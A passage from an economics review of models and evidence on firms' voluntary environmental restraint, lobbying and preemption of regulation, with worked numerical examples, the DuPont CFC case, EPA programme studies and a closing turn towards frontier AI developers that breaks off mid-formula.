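In Farzin and Zhao's model, lobbying makes clean technology less valuable. *When the weak win* (Damania 2001) finds that clean technology can also make lobbying less effective, which helps explain why old, polluting industries are so successful at winning lenient rules. By not investing in cleaner technology, a firm commits itself to a position where a strict rule would do it real damage, so a government that is open to lobbying gives it more concessions. Such industries obtain more while donating less,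 and they may refuse clean technology even when it would lower their production costs.

The polluter in *When the weak win* is a monopoly, but Glachant's formulas are enough to illustrate the idea. In the earlier example with a weight of 0.25 on welfare, the law set a standard of 0.25 and the firm spent 0.125 in all. Suppose the firm had kept an old technology that makes restraint twice as expensive. The legislator sets a standard of only 0.125, the contribution halves to 0.047 and the firm spends 0.0625 in all. The firm would therefore turn down the newer technology even if it were free, and even if it also reduced production costs by any amount less than 0.0625.

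In this illustration, staying dirty pays because the standard depends on the firm's costs, not because of the contributions. A legislator who cared only about welfare would set a standard of 1 for the cleaner firm and 0.5 for the dirtier one, and complying would cost them 0.5 and 0.25. The dirtier firm's advantage would then be four times as large as in the illustration. If the cost of restraint doubles, compliance becomes cheaper only if the standard falls by more than about 29 per cent. If legislators fixed the standard in advance and kept to it, the firm would adopt the better technology.

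*Protectionist Lobbying and Strategic Investment* (Damania 2003) applies the same reasoning to tariffs. An uncompetitive industry passes up profitable investments to show the government that losing its protection would be very costly. The firms in Maxwell's model of regulatory discretion have a similar motive for hiding how cheaply they could comply, but Damania's firms actually keep their costs high, which is harder to fake and does more lasting harm.

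*The Role of Investment in Environmental Lobbying Contests* (Friehe 2013) reaches the opposite conclusion. In its model, a firm and environmentalists lobby over whether an emissions tax will be introduced at all. The firm may invest more in clean technology than it would without lobbying, because the investment leads the environmentalists to spend less on lobbying.

The lobbying contest in Fleckinger and Glachant's model shows how this can happen, with environmentalists in place of the regulator. In the earlier example, each side had 1 at stake and the firm expected to lose 0.75. If a cleaner technology reduced the environmentalists' gain from the tax to 0.5 and the firm's loss to 0.8, the environmentalists would spend about 0.12 instead of 0.25. The chance of the tax passing would fall from 50 to 38 per cent, and the firm would expect to lose about 0.50.

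If the technology reduced the firm's loss to 0.8 but left the environmentalists' gain at 1, the chance of passage would rise to 56 per cent, because the firm would have less reason to fight. The firm would then expect to lose 0.64. Clean investment is therefore politically useful when it reduces the opponents' reason to campaign more than the firm's own reason to resist. Damania's result is more likely where a law is coming anyway and the dispute is over its strictness.

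### Does cheap blocking lead to lobbying?

These models suggest that firms will lobby against a threat they can block cheaply and restrain themselves when they can't. One way to test this is to extend Lyon and Maxwell's 2004 game, in which the industry can't lobby. The extension here, which is not theirs, lets the industry respond to the group's campaign by paying a blocking cost, b, to lower the chance that the law passes. The group foresees this when it decides whether to campaign.

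Suppose the standard M is 0.5, the organising cost k is 0.05 and the bill has an 80 per cent chance of passing. If the industry can't lobby, it needs voluntary effort of 0.4375 to keep the group from organising. This effort costs 0.191, while risking the bill costs 0.2 on average, so the industry preempts.

Now suppose that spending 0.02 on lobbying would lower the chance to 40 per cent. The group would still campaign, because a 40 per cent chance of 0.5 is worth 0.2 and a campaign costs only 0.05. The industry would expect to lose 0.12 in all, 0.1 from the law and 0.02 from lobbying. Preemption would now take effort of only 0.375, because the group has less to gain from a campaign that will meet resistance. But that effort would cost the industry 0.141, which is more than 0.12, so the industry lobbies and average restraint falls from 0.4375 to 0.2.

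So far the rule holds. But suppose the same 0.02 would lower the chance to 8 per cent. A campaign would then be worth only 0.04 to the group, less than it costs, so the group doesn't campaign. The industry makes no effort and, with nothing to lobby against, doesn't lobby either.

| Chance of passage if the industry lobbies | Effort needed for preemption | Cost of that effort | Expected cost of a fight | What happens |
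|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 (lobbying impossible) | 0.44 | 0.191 | 0.200 | the industry preempts |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.160 | 0.145 | the industry fights |
| 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.141 | 0.120 | the industry fights |
| 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.063 | 0.070 | the industry preempts |
| 0.08 | 0 | 0 | no campaign starts | no effort and no lobbying |

(Wherever the industry can lobby, doing so would still be worth 0.02 to it after it had made the effort shown, so the group is right to expect it.)

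When the industry can block a law cheaply, it needs to make less voluntary effort, but it is also willing to make less. Which falls faster depends on how effective the lobbying is. The effort needed is M − k/ρ, and k/ρ grows slowly at first, doubling from 0.0625 to 0.125 as ρ falls from 0.8 to 0.4. In that range, the industry's willingness falls faster, so it chooses to fight. But k/ρ doubles again, to 0.25, when ρ reaches 0.2. The group will then settle for half of what the law would require, and the industry is willing to offer that much.

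With these numbers, the industry fights if lobbying would lower the chance of passage to between about 22 and 69 per cent. It makes a large voluntary effort if lobbying is less effective than that, a small one if lobbying is more effective, and none if lobbying can lower the chance to 10 per cent or less. More effective lobbying can lead to more restraint. The public gets a guaranteed 0.25 if lobbying would lower the chance to 20 per cent, but an average of only 0.2 if lobbying would lower it to 40 per cent.

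Lobbying records are hard to interpret because an industry that spends little on lobbying may be politically weak, or so strong that nobody challenges it. Groll and O'Halloran (2025), in *Delegation and Lobbying*, also find the second case in a model of an agency that writes rules. The industry can lobby against a proposed rule, which burdens the agency. If lobbying is cheap for the industry relative to that burden, the agency proposes a rule that amounts to no regulation, and the industry never has to lobby.

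In the model, an agency that wants a rule of strictness 1 ends up with one of strictness 1 − β/(2α), where α measures the cost of lobbying to the industry and β the burden on the agency. If β is 1, the industry's lobbying effort rises from about 0.38 to 0.5 as α falls from 2 to 1, then shrinks to zero as α falls further to 0.5. Visible lobbying is therefore greatest when the cost of lobbying is moderate.

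Silence in the extended game requires the group to know how effective the industry's lobbying would be. A group that expected a 40 per cent chance of winning when the true figure was 8 per cent would campaign and probably lose, and both sides' spending would be visible. New issues probably produce more fights of this kind than old ones, because neither side has tested the other.

### Higher stakes

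So far the law has cost the industry at most 0.25. To see what happens when more is at stake, multiply the cost of every level of restraint by c. The industry now preempts only if

c(M − k/ρ)² < cρM² + b

where ρ is the chance of passage after lobbying. Dividing both sides by c leaves everything as it was except the blocking cost, which becomes b/c. A tenfold rise in the cost of compliance thus has the same effect on the industry's choice as a tenfold fall in the price of lobbying. Without lobbying, c cancels out and the stakes make no difference.

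Suppose lobbying costs 0.1 and lowers the chance of passage from 80 to 40 per cent. At the original compliance cost, lobbying would save the industry 0.1 on average, which only covers its cost, so the industry preempts with effort of 0.4375. If compliance costs five times as much, the industry that lobbies loses 0.5 on average from the law and 0.1 from lobbying, or 0.6 in all. Preemption would take effort of 0.375 and cost 0.703, so the industry lobbies instead. Lobbying still costs 0.1, but that is now 8 per cent of what the law would cost, down from 40 per cent.

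This is a reason to expect more lobbying from industries that could lose a lot, and it fits Lyon and Maxwell's assumption that taxes are less likely to pass when they would cause larger losses. But it depends on b staying the same as the stakes rise. A law that would cost an industry billions is likely to attract journalists, rival lobbies and voters, who make legislators harder to persuade. If b rises in proportion to c, the industry makes the same choice as before.

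The group's stakes may rise too, which especially changes the silent case. Suppose that spending 0.02 on lobbying again cuts the chance of a law to 8 per cent, but that restraint is ten times as costly to the industry and ten times as valuable to the group. An 8 per cent chance of a law is now worth 0.4 to the group, eight times the cost of a campaign, so the group campaigns. To prevent the campaign, the industry would need voluntary effort of 0.4375, at a cost of 1.91, whereas a fight would cost it only 0.22. The industry therefore fights and will probably win, and voluntary effort remains at zero.

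## Firms that act early to bring regulation on or to shape it

In nearly all the models so far, firms would rather have no law. But a law also binds a firm's competitors, and a firm that can comply more cheaply than they can may benefit from it. Economists call this *raising rivals' costs*. It gives such a firm a reason to restrain itself early and then ask for a law that requires the same restraint.

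The cost difference has to be large for a rule to raise one firm's profit. Denicolò (2008), in *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance*, gives an example with two firms in a Cournot market. No buyer will pay more than 1, and without a rule production costs nothing, so each firm makes a profit of 0.111. If a rule adds 0.125 to one firm's cost per unit and 0.375 to the other's, the first firm's profit rises to 0.141, because its rival cuts production and the price goes up. The rival's profit falls to 0.016.

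In this market a firm gains only if the rule costs its rival more than twice as much as it costs the firm itself. With a smaller advantage, the extra sales don't make up for the firm's own higher costs. If a third firm sold in the same market from a country where the law didn't apply, the rule would have to cost the domestic rival more than three times as much as it costs the firm.

Cost differences of this kind can split an industry. In 2009 the US House of Representatives passed a bill to cap greenhouse gas emissions. The aluminium producer Alcoa supported it, although smelting uses a lot of energy, while its competitor Noranda threatened to move to Mexico. A firm may also discover its advantage only after a rule is adopted. Xcel Energy, Colorado's largest electricity provider, opposed a renewable energy standard that voters approved in 2004. It then found that the standard was much harder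 on its competitors' ageing gas plants, and by 2007 it was campaigning for a stricter one.

### Investing first and lobbying afterwards

A firm that starts with no advantage can create one. *Corporate lobbying for environmental protection* (Grey, 2017) models two initially identical polluters, each of which can pay for a clean technology. The government then sets a pollution tax, and both firms can offer it donations to change the rate. The government already knows the firms' technologies and the harm that pollution does, so it has nothing to learn from them.

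Suppose each unit of pollution causes harm of 0.3, and customers buy the same total amount whatever the price. If both firms stay dirty, customers bear the whole tax, and each firm has half the market and earns 0.0625. If one firm goes clean and the government ignores donations, the tax is 0.3, and the clean firm takes 80 per cent of the market and earns 0.16.

If the government instead values a dollar of donations as much as 25 cents of welfare, the tax rises to 0.4, a third more than the harm. The clean firm takes 90 per cent of the market and earns about 0.174 after its donation. It would pay up to 0.111 for the technology, compared with 0.0975 if it couldn't lobby, so at a price of 0.105 it invests only because it can lobby. The other firm stays dirty because it would pay no more than 0.06 for the technology once its rival is clean.

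Grey finds that when lobbying leads a firm to invest like this, society gains, at least if demand hardly responds to price. In the example, the gain is 0.085 after subtracting the cost of the technology. But lobbying raises the highest price the firm will pay for the technology by only about 14 per cent, and Grey finds that lobbying matters less when customers buy less as prices rise.

The clean firm wins the lobbying contest because it gains 0.0425 when the tax rises from 0.3 to 0.4, while its rival loses only 0.0075. Grey shows that lobbying pushes the tax above the level of the harm only if a higher tax raises the industry's total profit. Denicolò's example doesn't meet that condition, because one firm gains 0.030 from the rule and the other loses 0.095. In an open bidding contest, the firm that opposes the rule could outspend the firm that supports it.

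Grey admits that the model often predicts badly, since polluting industries tend to unite against regulation. Firms do much of their lobbying through trade associations, which depend on consensus. A firm that goes clean also risks the next government cancelling the tax. The firms with the most to gain may be small newcomers without the money or contacts to lobby.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

Grey's main example is the American chemical company DuPont, the largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosols and foam. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs could damage the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont resisted regulation for more than a decade. In March 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs, and two years later governments agreed on a worldwide phase-out.

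Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, explain what DuPont stood to gain from CFC regulation. (James Maxwell is not the John Maxwell of the preemption models.) The most common CFCs no longer earned much, while the company expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of CFCs. Its scientists had identified several candidates by the late 1970s, but no customer would pay for them while CFCs were available, so regulation would create the market. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker* quotes a DuPont manager who described chemicals of this kind as a business "where you make money at the beginning and the end of a life cycle".

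Grey suggests that DuPont wanted to take market share from its European rivals. Maxwell and Briscoe's account fits that less well, because they count all the large producers as winners and the small ones as losers, especially those in developing countries, which couldn't make the substitutes. So the rivals that a rule burdens may not be the firm's most prominent competitors.

DuPont did not follow a settled plan either. The Greenpeace case study *Du Pont* quotes a letter of 4 March 1988 in which the company's chairman told senators that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts. Less than three weeks later, after a scientific panel reported that the ozone layer was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, DuPont announced its phase-out. The company said it had changed its position only because of the science. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, its officials also knew that the panel's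 findings would speed up regulation.

A firm that helps to bring regulation on can't count on controlling what follows. DuPont, for example, gained less than it had hoped. In 1990 Congress imposed a windfall tax on CFCs and restricted some of the substitutes. Electronics companies had bought the most profitable of DuPont's remaining CFCs to clean circuit boards, but they switched to water-based cleaning or stopped cleaning the boards.

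### Early effort as evidence about costs

Writing in *Regulation*, Lyon interprets DuPont's voluntary phase-out of CFCs as a signal to regulators that alternatives were feasible, and a more convincing one than ordinary lobbying. Denicolò models when such a signal is believable.

In the model, the government doesn't know what a clean technology costs. Suppose the technology adds either nothing or 0.125 to the more efficient firm's cost per unit, and 0.25 more than that to its rival's. If each unit of pollution does harm of 0.2, a law is worth having only when the cost is low. The government will regulate if it thinks the chance of a low cost is above 33 per cent. It initially puts that chance at 20 per cent, so it doesn't regulate.

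The efficient firm can't prove that its cost is low by announcing it, because the government knows the firm would gain from the law whether its cost was low or high. It can instead use the clean technology before anyone requires it. This costs the firm nothing if the technology is cheap. If the technology is expensive, the firm gives up 0.049 of profit now for a law that would later be worth 0.030. A high-cost firm therefore won't imitate a low-cost one if the periods before and after the law matter equally, so the government can trust early use as a sign of low cost and regulate.

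The signal becomes less reliable when the firm expects to benefit from the law for a long time. Once the later period counts for more than about 1.65 times the earlier one, bluffing can pay. If it counts for three times as much, a high-cost firm makes the early effort about half the time. The government, which can no longer be sure what the effort means, responds with a law 55 per cent of the time. In two thirds of those cases the cost is actually high, and a fully informed government would not have regulated. On average, society does no better under these laws than it would have done without any. (In another possible outcome, which Denicolò considers less reasonable, no firm makes an early effort and no law follows.)

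Even an accurate signal can lead to a bad law. Lyon points out that better information helps society only if policymakers weigh everyone's interests fairly. A regulator who mainly wants to help a domestic firm might use the same information to justify a rule that reduces competition and does little for the environment.

Denicolò's best example is petrol in California. The oil company Arco developed a cleaner fuel in the 1980s and asked the state's regulator to base its 1996 standards on that fuel. The industry association strongly opposed the new rules, but Arco, the largest firm, supported them. A case study that Denicolò cites found that the industry became more concentrated afterwards, as we would expect if the rules hurt Arco's rivals more than Arco.

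Established firms can also use early effort to keep newcomers out. In Urpelainen's *Frontrunners and Laggards*, firms act voluntarily to bring on a rule that makes it harder to enter the market. The regulator is again unsure how much compliance costs. The firms' effort gives it a better estimate and credibly commits them to keep producing.

Urpelainen warns about that estimate because only companies with low costs install the technology. Suppose companies' costs are spread evenly over the whole numbers from 1 to 10, so the average is 5.5. If only companies with costs of 4 or less install it, their average is 2.5. Compliance then looks much cheaper than forecast, although the forecasts were right about the industry as a whole.

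Firms may also restrain themselves early to win leniency, in which case early effort is a sign of high compliance costs, not low ones. Suppose restraint now costs any firm 3, and regulators will later go easy on firms they believe would struggle with a rule. Leniency would be worth 5 to a high-cost firm but only 2 to a low-cost firm. Only the high-cost firm gains by restraining itself, so regulators can identify it by its effort. Once the law takes effect, that firm may do less than it did voluntarily, because it has won easier terms.

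### Telling preemption from an attempt to burden rivals

| Purpose of the early effort | What the regulator doesn't know | Who gains from a law | What an observer would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preempting a law | nothing, in the simplest models | those who wanted the law | firms restrain themselves and oppose a binding rule |
| Taking customers from a dirtier rival | nothing | the clean firm, and usually the public | one firm invests and lobbies for a strict rule while its rival opposes it |
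| Showing that compliance is cheap | the cost of compliance | the efficient firm, and the public if costs really are low | one firm acts early, and a law that it welcomes follows |
| Keeping newcomers out | the cost of compliance | established firms, and sometimes the public | a law follows, few firms enter, and compliance costs less than forecast |
| Winning leniency | which firms would struggle | high-cost firms, compared with equal treatment | firms do more before the law than after it |

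Two questions help show why a firm acted early. One is whether it supports a binding version of its own practice, and the other is whether that rule would cost its rivals more than it would cost the firm. The order of events is less useful, because the firm may have invited the law that followed its early effort or may have tried and failed to prevent it.

An observer should compare the rule a firm supports with the one it would otherwise have faced. In 1987 DuPont backed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that cut CFC production by half. The US Environmental Protection Agency wanted a complete phase-out within ten years, while DuPont wanted one over twenty to thirty years. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, the company favoured the treaty over a stricter American law. Supporting the treaty was close to preemption, even though the treaty was binding. By 1991 DuPont was urging the agency to speed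 up the phase-out, which looks more like an attempt to hurry customers towards its CFC substitutes.

Comparing costs can also mislead, because a firm that has already paid for a practice has little left to pay when a law requires it. If the clean technology adds 0.125 to the unit cost of both of Denicolò's firms, a firm committed to using it alone earns 0.0625. A law that also bound its rival would raise that to 0.085, so the firm would support the law to stop its rival from free-riding, despite having no cost advantage. But it earned 0.111 before either firm acted, so it wouldn't have adopted the technology in order to bring the law on. Evidence that a firm set out to burden its rivals is therefore stronger if the law leaves the firm better off than if nobody had acted.

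### Regulatory capture and good rules

Critics often accuse firms that support regulation of *regulatory capture*, or bending the rules to their own advantage. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that large technology companies often promote standards that mirror their own practices, knowing that competitors with fewer resources or different designs will struggle to comply. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, applies the theory of "Bootleggers and Baptists" to AI. The name comes from bans on alcohol sales, which religious campaigners supported on principle and illegal sellers supported for profit. In R Street's version, advocates of AI safety are the Baptists, and AI companies that back legislation are the suspected bootleggers.

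Capture can be profitable even for a firm with no cost advantage. In another of Denicolò's examples, a single established firm faces a newcomer that must pay 0.1 to enter the market. Without a rule, the newcomer would earn 0.111 before paying the entry cost, so it enters, and the established firm also earns 0.111. A rule that adds 0.125 to both firms' unit costs would reduce the newcomer's earnings to 0.085, which is less than the entry cost, so it would stay out. The established firm would then earn 0.191 as a monopolist.

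With these numbers, the rule still benefits society if each unit of pollution does more than about 0.09 of harm, even after counting the damage done by the monopoly. The established firm wants the rule whether the harm is 0.01 or 0.5, so its self-interested support is not evidence that the rule is either good or bad. Counts of corporate influence, such as the 249 cases that fit patterns of capture in AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, are likewise not evidence of whether the rules involved are good or bad.

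Maxwell and Briscoe go further and recommend that environmentalists look for firms that would profit from regulation, to form coalitions of "the green and the greedy". The CFC phase-out is a strong case for such alliances, and Lyon judges that its environmental benefits probably outweighed any loss of competition. But the allies' interests can diverge later. The Intercept (2018) reported that Chemours, a DuPont spin-off that makes newer refrigerants, had sought the Environmental Protection Agency's help in securing a "level playing field" against natural alternatives. A rule that protected Chemours from those alternatives would not necessarily help the environment.

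Some of the conflict depends on how legislators write the rule. If a law requires a result but leaves the method open, rivals can look for cheaper ways to comply than copying the firm that asked for the law. The public would keep most of the benefit, and the firm would lose part of its advantage. If the firm then withdrew its support, that would suggest it had mainly wanted to burden its rivals.

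## Evidence on the points where the models disagree

Much of the evidence on how firms respond to a threat of regulation comes from American factories in the late 1980s and 1990s. A 1986 law made manufacturers report how much of several hundred toxic chemicals they released, and in 1989 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began publishing the figures in its Toxic Release Inventory. No law required firms to cut their releases of many of these chemicals, so economists could treat later cuts as voluntary and ask whether firms cut more where the threat of regulation was greater.

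### Does a greater threat bring more effort?

Maxwell and colleagues tested their model on 17 of these chemicals, using data for each American state from 1987 to 1992. Total releases of the 17 fell by 40 per cent over the period. To compare states of different sizes, they divided releases by the value of goods shipped by the seven industries that produced most of the pollution. They measured the threat of regulation by the number of Sierra Club and Natural Resources Defense Council members per thousand residents, which reflects both how much people care and how easily they can organise.

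Pollution may also affect membership, since people who care about the environment may prefer to live in cleaner states. Maxwell and colleagues therefore predicted each state's membership from its education level, Republican vote and other characteristics, then checked whether states with higher predicted membership had lower releases.

In the 1998 manuscript, the average state had 2.2 members per thousand residents, and one more member per thousand was associated with releases per dollar about 5 per cent below the average. The estimate is only just statistically significant by the usual test.

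The effect is in the direction the model predicts, but it is small. Releases per dollar fell each year by about 9 per cent of the average regardless of membership, so a state would have needed almost two extra members per thousand to match one year of that general decline. A growing threat of federal regulation could have caused the decline, but so could better technology. Investors may also have contributed. Maxwell and colleagues cite studies showing that share prices of reporting firms fell on the day the EPA first published the figures, and that the firms whose shares fell most later cut their releases more than others in their industry.

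The method also assumes that education and voting affect releases only through conservation membership, which is doubtful. A Republican state may be less likely to pass a pollution law regardless of how many Sierra Club members it has. If so, part of the estimated effect of membership is an effect of the probability that a law passes, ρ.

The same figures give weak evidence about the blocking cost, b. Releases per dollar were higher in states where the seven industries were larger, and Maxwell and colleagues presume that those industries had more political influence there. This would fit the view that lobbying power displaces voluntary effort, but those states may simply have had dirtier kinds of factories.

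Montana was the only state where releases per dollar did not fall. Maxwell and colleagues cautiously interpret this as a blockade, in which campaigning for a law was still too expensive even after the EPA published the figures. As support, they note that Anaconda Copper dominated Montana's politics for much of the first half of the twentieth century. The explanation is plausible, but one state can't confirm it, and in a state with little industry a few plants could account for the whole pattern.

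Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, studied individual companies instead of states. In 1991 the EPA launched the 33/50 programme, which aimed to cut releases of the same 17 chemicals from 1988 levels by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995. Joining was voluntary, and the agency couldn't enforce companies' pledges. It eventually invited about 10,000 companies, and 1,294 joined.

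(Maxwell and colleagues describe all 17 chemicals as unregulated. Innes and Sam note that two of them damaged the ozone layer and so came under the Montreal Protocol, though those two made up less than 15 per cent of releases in 1988.)

Innes and Sam compared 165 manufacturers that joined in 1991 with 160 that did not. They measured the threat by Sierra Club membership in the states where each company had its plants. After controlling for size, industry, past enforcement and other differences, they found that companies facing more members were more likely to join. Their coefficients imply that 10 per cent more members than average raised the share of companies joining by about 1.4 to 2.4 percentage points. (The article gives these figures for a 1 per cent rise, which is ten times the effect the coefficients imply.) Ten per cent more members was also associated with about 3 per cent lower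 releases.

These results depend on the adjustments. In the raw figures, the states where joining companies had plants had slightly fewer members than the states where non-joining companies had plants.

Innes and Sam also found that companies that had recently faced an enforcement action under the Clean Air Act were 12 percentage points more likely to join. These companies probably hoped for gentler treatment under existing laws, which is a rival explanation to preventing new laws. The two motives are hard to separate because regulators also seem to have taken more enforcement action where the Sierra Club had more members. Maxwell and colleagues acknowledge that their own measure is ambiguous in the same way, since it may reflect how strictly a state would enforce federal rules.

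Economists disagree about how much the programme achieved. Innes and Sam estimate that joining cut companies' releases by over 45 per cent of their 1990 level, mostly in the first year. An earlier study by Khanna and Damon put the reduction below 19 per cent, and a later one by Vidovic and Khanna argued that the effect disappears after allowing for general trends. Segerson lists Khanna and Damon among those who argue that voluntary approaches work best under a strong threat, so part of the case for strong threats rests on a programme whose effect is disputed.

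Innes and Sam also found lower releases in more concentrated industries, whereas Arora and Cason's earlier work had suggested the opposite. Companies in a concentrated industry can coordinate more easily to head off a law, but as Innes and Sam point out, they may also volunteer to bring on rules that burden their rivals. The result therefore doesn't show how much free-riding weakens preemption.

### A proposed rule for metal finishers

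Metal finishers faced a specific proposal for regulation, which is a more direct measure of threat than Sierra Club membership. In 1995 the EPA proposed limits on waste water from plants that make metal products and machinery, and in 2001 it proposed stricter ones. Meanwhile it worked with trade associations and others to set up the Strategic Goals Program, which asked metal finishers to meet voluntary targets by 2002. In *Evaluating the role of EPA policy levers*, Brouhle, Griffiths and Wolverton (2009) followed 199 plants, 65 of which had joined the programme by 1999.

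The measure of each plant's exposure to the threat was the share of its air emissions that came from chemicals covered by the proposed rule. Few plants reported any releases to surface water, and the same processes often produce both air and water pollution. A plant whose air emissions all came from covered chemicals was 11 to 20 percentage points more likely to join than a plant that emitted none of them, but the difference was statistically significant only in a smaller sample of 166 plants. Members of the main trade association were 33 to 38 percentage points more likely to join than non-members.

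Joining made little difference to emissions over the whole period. Brouhle and colleagues conclude that the threat of the rule did affect them, and that plants responded to both the first proposal and the stricter one. But in this part of the study they measure the threat by the change in the share of a plant's emissions that the rule would cover, and they calculate that change from the same data as the emissions they want to explain.

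Suppose a plant emits 500 pounds of covered chemicals and 500 pounds of others, then adopts a cheaper process that happens to halve the covered chemicals. Its total emissions fall by a quarter, and the covered share falls from 50 to 33 per cent. The two would also fall together if the plant had responded to the proposed rule, but here the rule played no part in its decision.

The averages only weakly support the idea that the rule drove the cuts. Air emissions from the 199 plants fell by about half between 1995 and 2003, while the average plant's covered share fell by only three percentage points, from 39 per cent. If plants had mainly wanted to escape the rule, we would expect emissions of covered chemicals to have fallen much faster than the rest, unless the same changes in production reduced both. It would have been more convincing to show that plants with a large covered share in 1995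 later made deeper cuts than plants with a small one.

Brouhle and colleagues also find that plants likely to join the programme cut their emissions less than other plants did before 2000 and more afterwards, when the proposed rule became stricter. This fits models in which a stronger threat makes a negotiated target more effective. It also fits the simpler explanation that the plants had promised to meet their targets by 2002 and put off much of the work.

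### Does voluntary effort weaken the demand for a law?

Preemption works only if people who want a law lose interest when firms restrain themselves. An experiment can test this by varying what people learn about firms' efforts while keeping the underlying problem the same. Pollution figures are not enough to test it, because a law that never passes might have failed even if firms had done nothing.

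Malhotra and colleagues ran such experiments on voters, activists and government officials, with help from the conservation group Audubon in reaching the activists. Information about relatively modest voluntary environmental programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government rules. According to *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, the study covered six environmental issues, and scholars had generally not asked whether private rules change what voters want from government.

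In the models, voters and activists decide whether a campaign starts, while officials affect whether a proposed law passes. In Lyon and Maxwell's 2004 game, voluntary effort does not affect the probability that the law passes. The officials' response suggests that it does, as Fleckinger and Glachant assume when their regulator works less hard for a law that would add less to what firms already do voluntarily.

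Organising costs can't easily explain these results, because survey respondents can say they want a law without having to organise. In Lyon and Maxwell's game, a group that could campaign for free would keep demanding a law until firms had adopted its full standard, but the respondents settled for less. They may have thought that further restraint was worth little, or that strict rules would be costly. They may also have overestimated what the programmes achieved.

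The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part. In an earlier version of the paper, from 2017, Malhotra and colleagues made the stronger claim that they saw the response "only when nearly all companies within an industry joined". If support for a law falls only at that point, each company is pivotal, like the rivals in Maxwell and colleagues' model, and has less reason to free-ride than if support fell a little with each new member, but a single company that refuses to join can also make the whole effort fail.

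Malhotra (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2019) suggests that the mechanism extends beyond pollution. For example, circuit breakers that halt trading on stock markets may keep the government from imposing a tax.

Experiments of this kind measure opinions, but the models are about actions that take money or effort. Someone who tells a researcher that a law is now less necessary might still give money to a group campaigning for it. In a real dispute, campaigners would also try to persuade the public that the firms' programme was inadequate. The experiments support one step in the preemption argument, but they do not show how often firms prevent laws this way.

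The EPA said that joining the 33/50 programme would bring no relief from normal enforcement. Innes and Sam nevertheless estimate that by 1995 joining had reduced inspections of a company's plants by 26 to 37 per cent and the likelihood of enforcement action by 44 per cent. Regulators thus seem to have rewarded voluntary effort, but the reward was lighter enforcement of existing law.

For metal finishers, by contrast, the EPA proposed stricter limits in 2001, more than three years after the voluntary programme began, and argued that it would be wrong to leave them out. It exempted them in February 2003 because its analysis showed that the rule would close half of the industry's job shops, the plants that finish metal for other companies. That reason is closer to Damania's theory that struggling industries win lenient rules than to preemption.

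### Does effort collapse when the threat is strong?

In some versions of Maxwell and colleagues' model, firms stop regulating themselves when their opponents can organise very easily. The researchers suggest this could have happened in states with extremely strong conservation groups, such as California, once the Toxic Release Inventory made campaigning even easier, but they don't test the idea. Releases per dollar fell outside Montana, so there is no obvious sign that firms stopped. However, the main estimates fit a straight line between conservation group membership and releases, so they couldn't have detected such a change.

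The earlier example with cheap restraint shows the problem. Suppose the opponents of five industries face organising costs of 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.2. The industries' efforts are then 0, 0.62, 1.12, 1.44 and 0. A straight line fitted to these points shows effort rising by about 0.44 for each one-unit fall in organising cost, although the industry whose opponents have the lowest cost makes no effort.

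Innes and Sam come closer to a test, because they allow the effect of Sierra Club membership to vary with its level. In their estimates, a company's likelihood of joining the 33/50 programme rises with membership up to about 3.7 members per thousand residents and then falls. Average membership was about 2.4 per thousand. For a company with an even chance of joining at that average, the estimates imply roughly a 29 per cent chance at one member per thousand, 56 per cent at 3.7 and 35 per cent at six.

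The evidence for this apparent collapse is weak. Innes and Sam fit a symmetrical curve, so a steep rise at low membership produces a fall at high membership even if the data include few companies in that range. Their estimates for pollution show no statistically significant bend. Companies that didn't join could still have cut their releases.

They also estimated that, among the heaviest polluters, a larger Sierra Club membership made companies less likely to join. We would expect this if companies with a lot to lose preferred to fight. However, heavy polluters were already more likely to join, so outside pressure may have mattered less to them.

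Lyon and Maxwell's prediction about middling probabilities is harder to test, because Sierra Club membership doesn't measure how likely a law is to pass. In their game, an industry that faces cheap campaigns makes a small effort when a law is very unlikely and a large one when it is almost certain. A researcher who compared only those two cases would conclude that effort rises with the probability of a law. To find the predicted gap at middling probabilities, they would need many cases in that range. They would also need a separate estimate of what campaigners had to spend, because the gap disappears when organising is expensive.

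Counting bills would be a poor substitute for estimating these quantities. When preemption works in the models, no campaign starts, so an industry under a serious threat may face no bills. Bills appear in industries where firms did too little to prevent them, and a study of only those industries would leave out every successful case of preemption.

A researcher who found firms making no effort would also need to know why. The models give at least four possible reasons, and pollution figures alone wouldn't show which one applies.

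| Why firms make no effort | Cost of organising a campaign | Campaign for a law | Lobbying by firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigning is too expensive (a blockade) | high | none | none |
| Firms could easily block any law | may be low | none | none |
| Preemption would cost more than a fight | low | yes | yes |
| The bill may well fail without any lobbying | low | yes | little or none |

Researchers would therefore need records of campaign spending and lobbying as well as restraint, and they would have to separate voluntary restraint from restraint that a law required. In the example where restraint costs firms little, the law that follows a collapse requires nearly as much restraint as firms had practiced voluntarily, so pollution data alone would show almost no change.

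Firms that expect a law may also cut pollution early simply to spread the cost of complying, as they do in Farzin and Zhao's model. A sudden fall in the cost of campaigning would make a better test, especially if it affected some places more than others. The publication of the Toxic Release Inventory was such an event, but its figures begin with 1987, after Congress had passed the reporting law, so companies may have started to respond before the first year of data.

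The metal finishers' exemption allows the reverse test, because it removed a specific threat on a known date. If the proposed rule had been driving the cuts, plants with a large share of covered chemicals should have slowed their cuts after February 2003 more than plants with a small share. Their emissions need not have risen, since they would probably have kept using equipment they had already installed. Brouhle and colleagues' data end in 2003, too early to show whether the cuts slowed.

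## Which parameter values fit frontier AI developers

Nobody records most of the quantities in these models, such as the cost of a campaign relative to the law's value to the campaigners. For *frontier AI developers*, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, lobbying filings, election spending and counts of state bills at least put limits on these quantities.

In the extended game, where firms can lobby, the industry preempts a law when c(M − k/ρ)² < cρM² + b. Dividing both sides by cM² shows that the outcome depends on only three numbers:

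(1 − (k/M)/ρ)² < ρ + b/(cM²)

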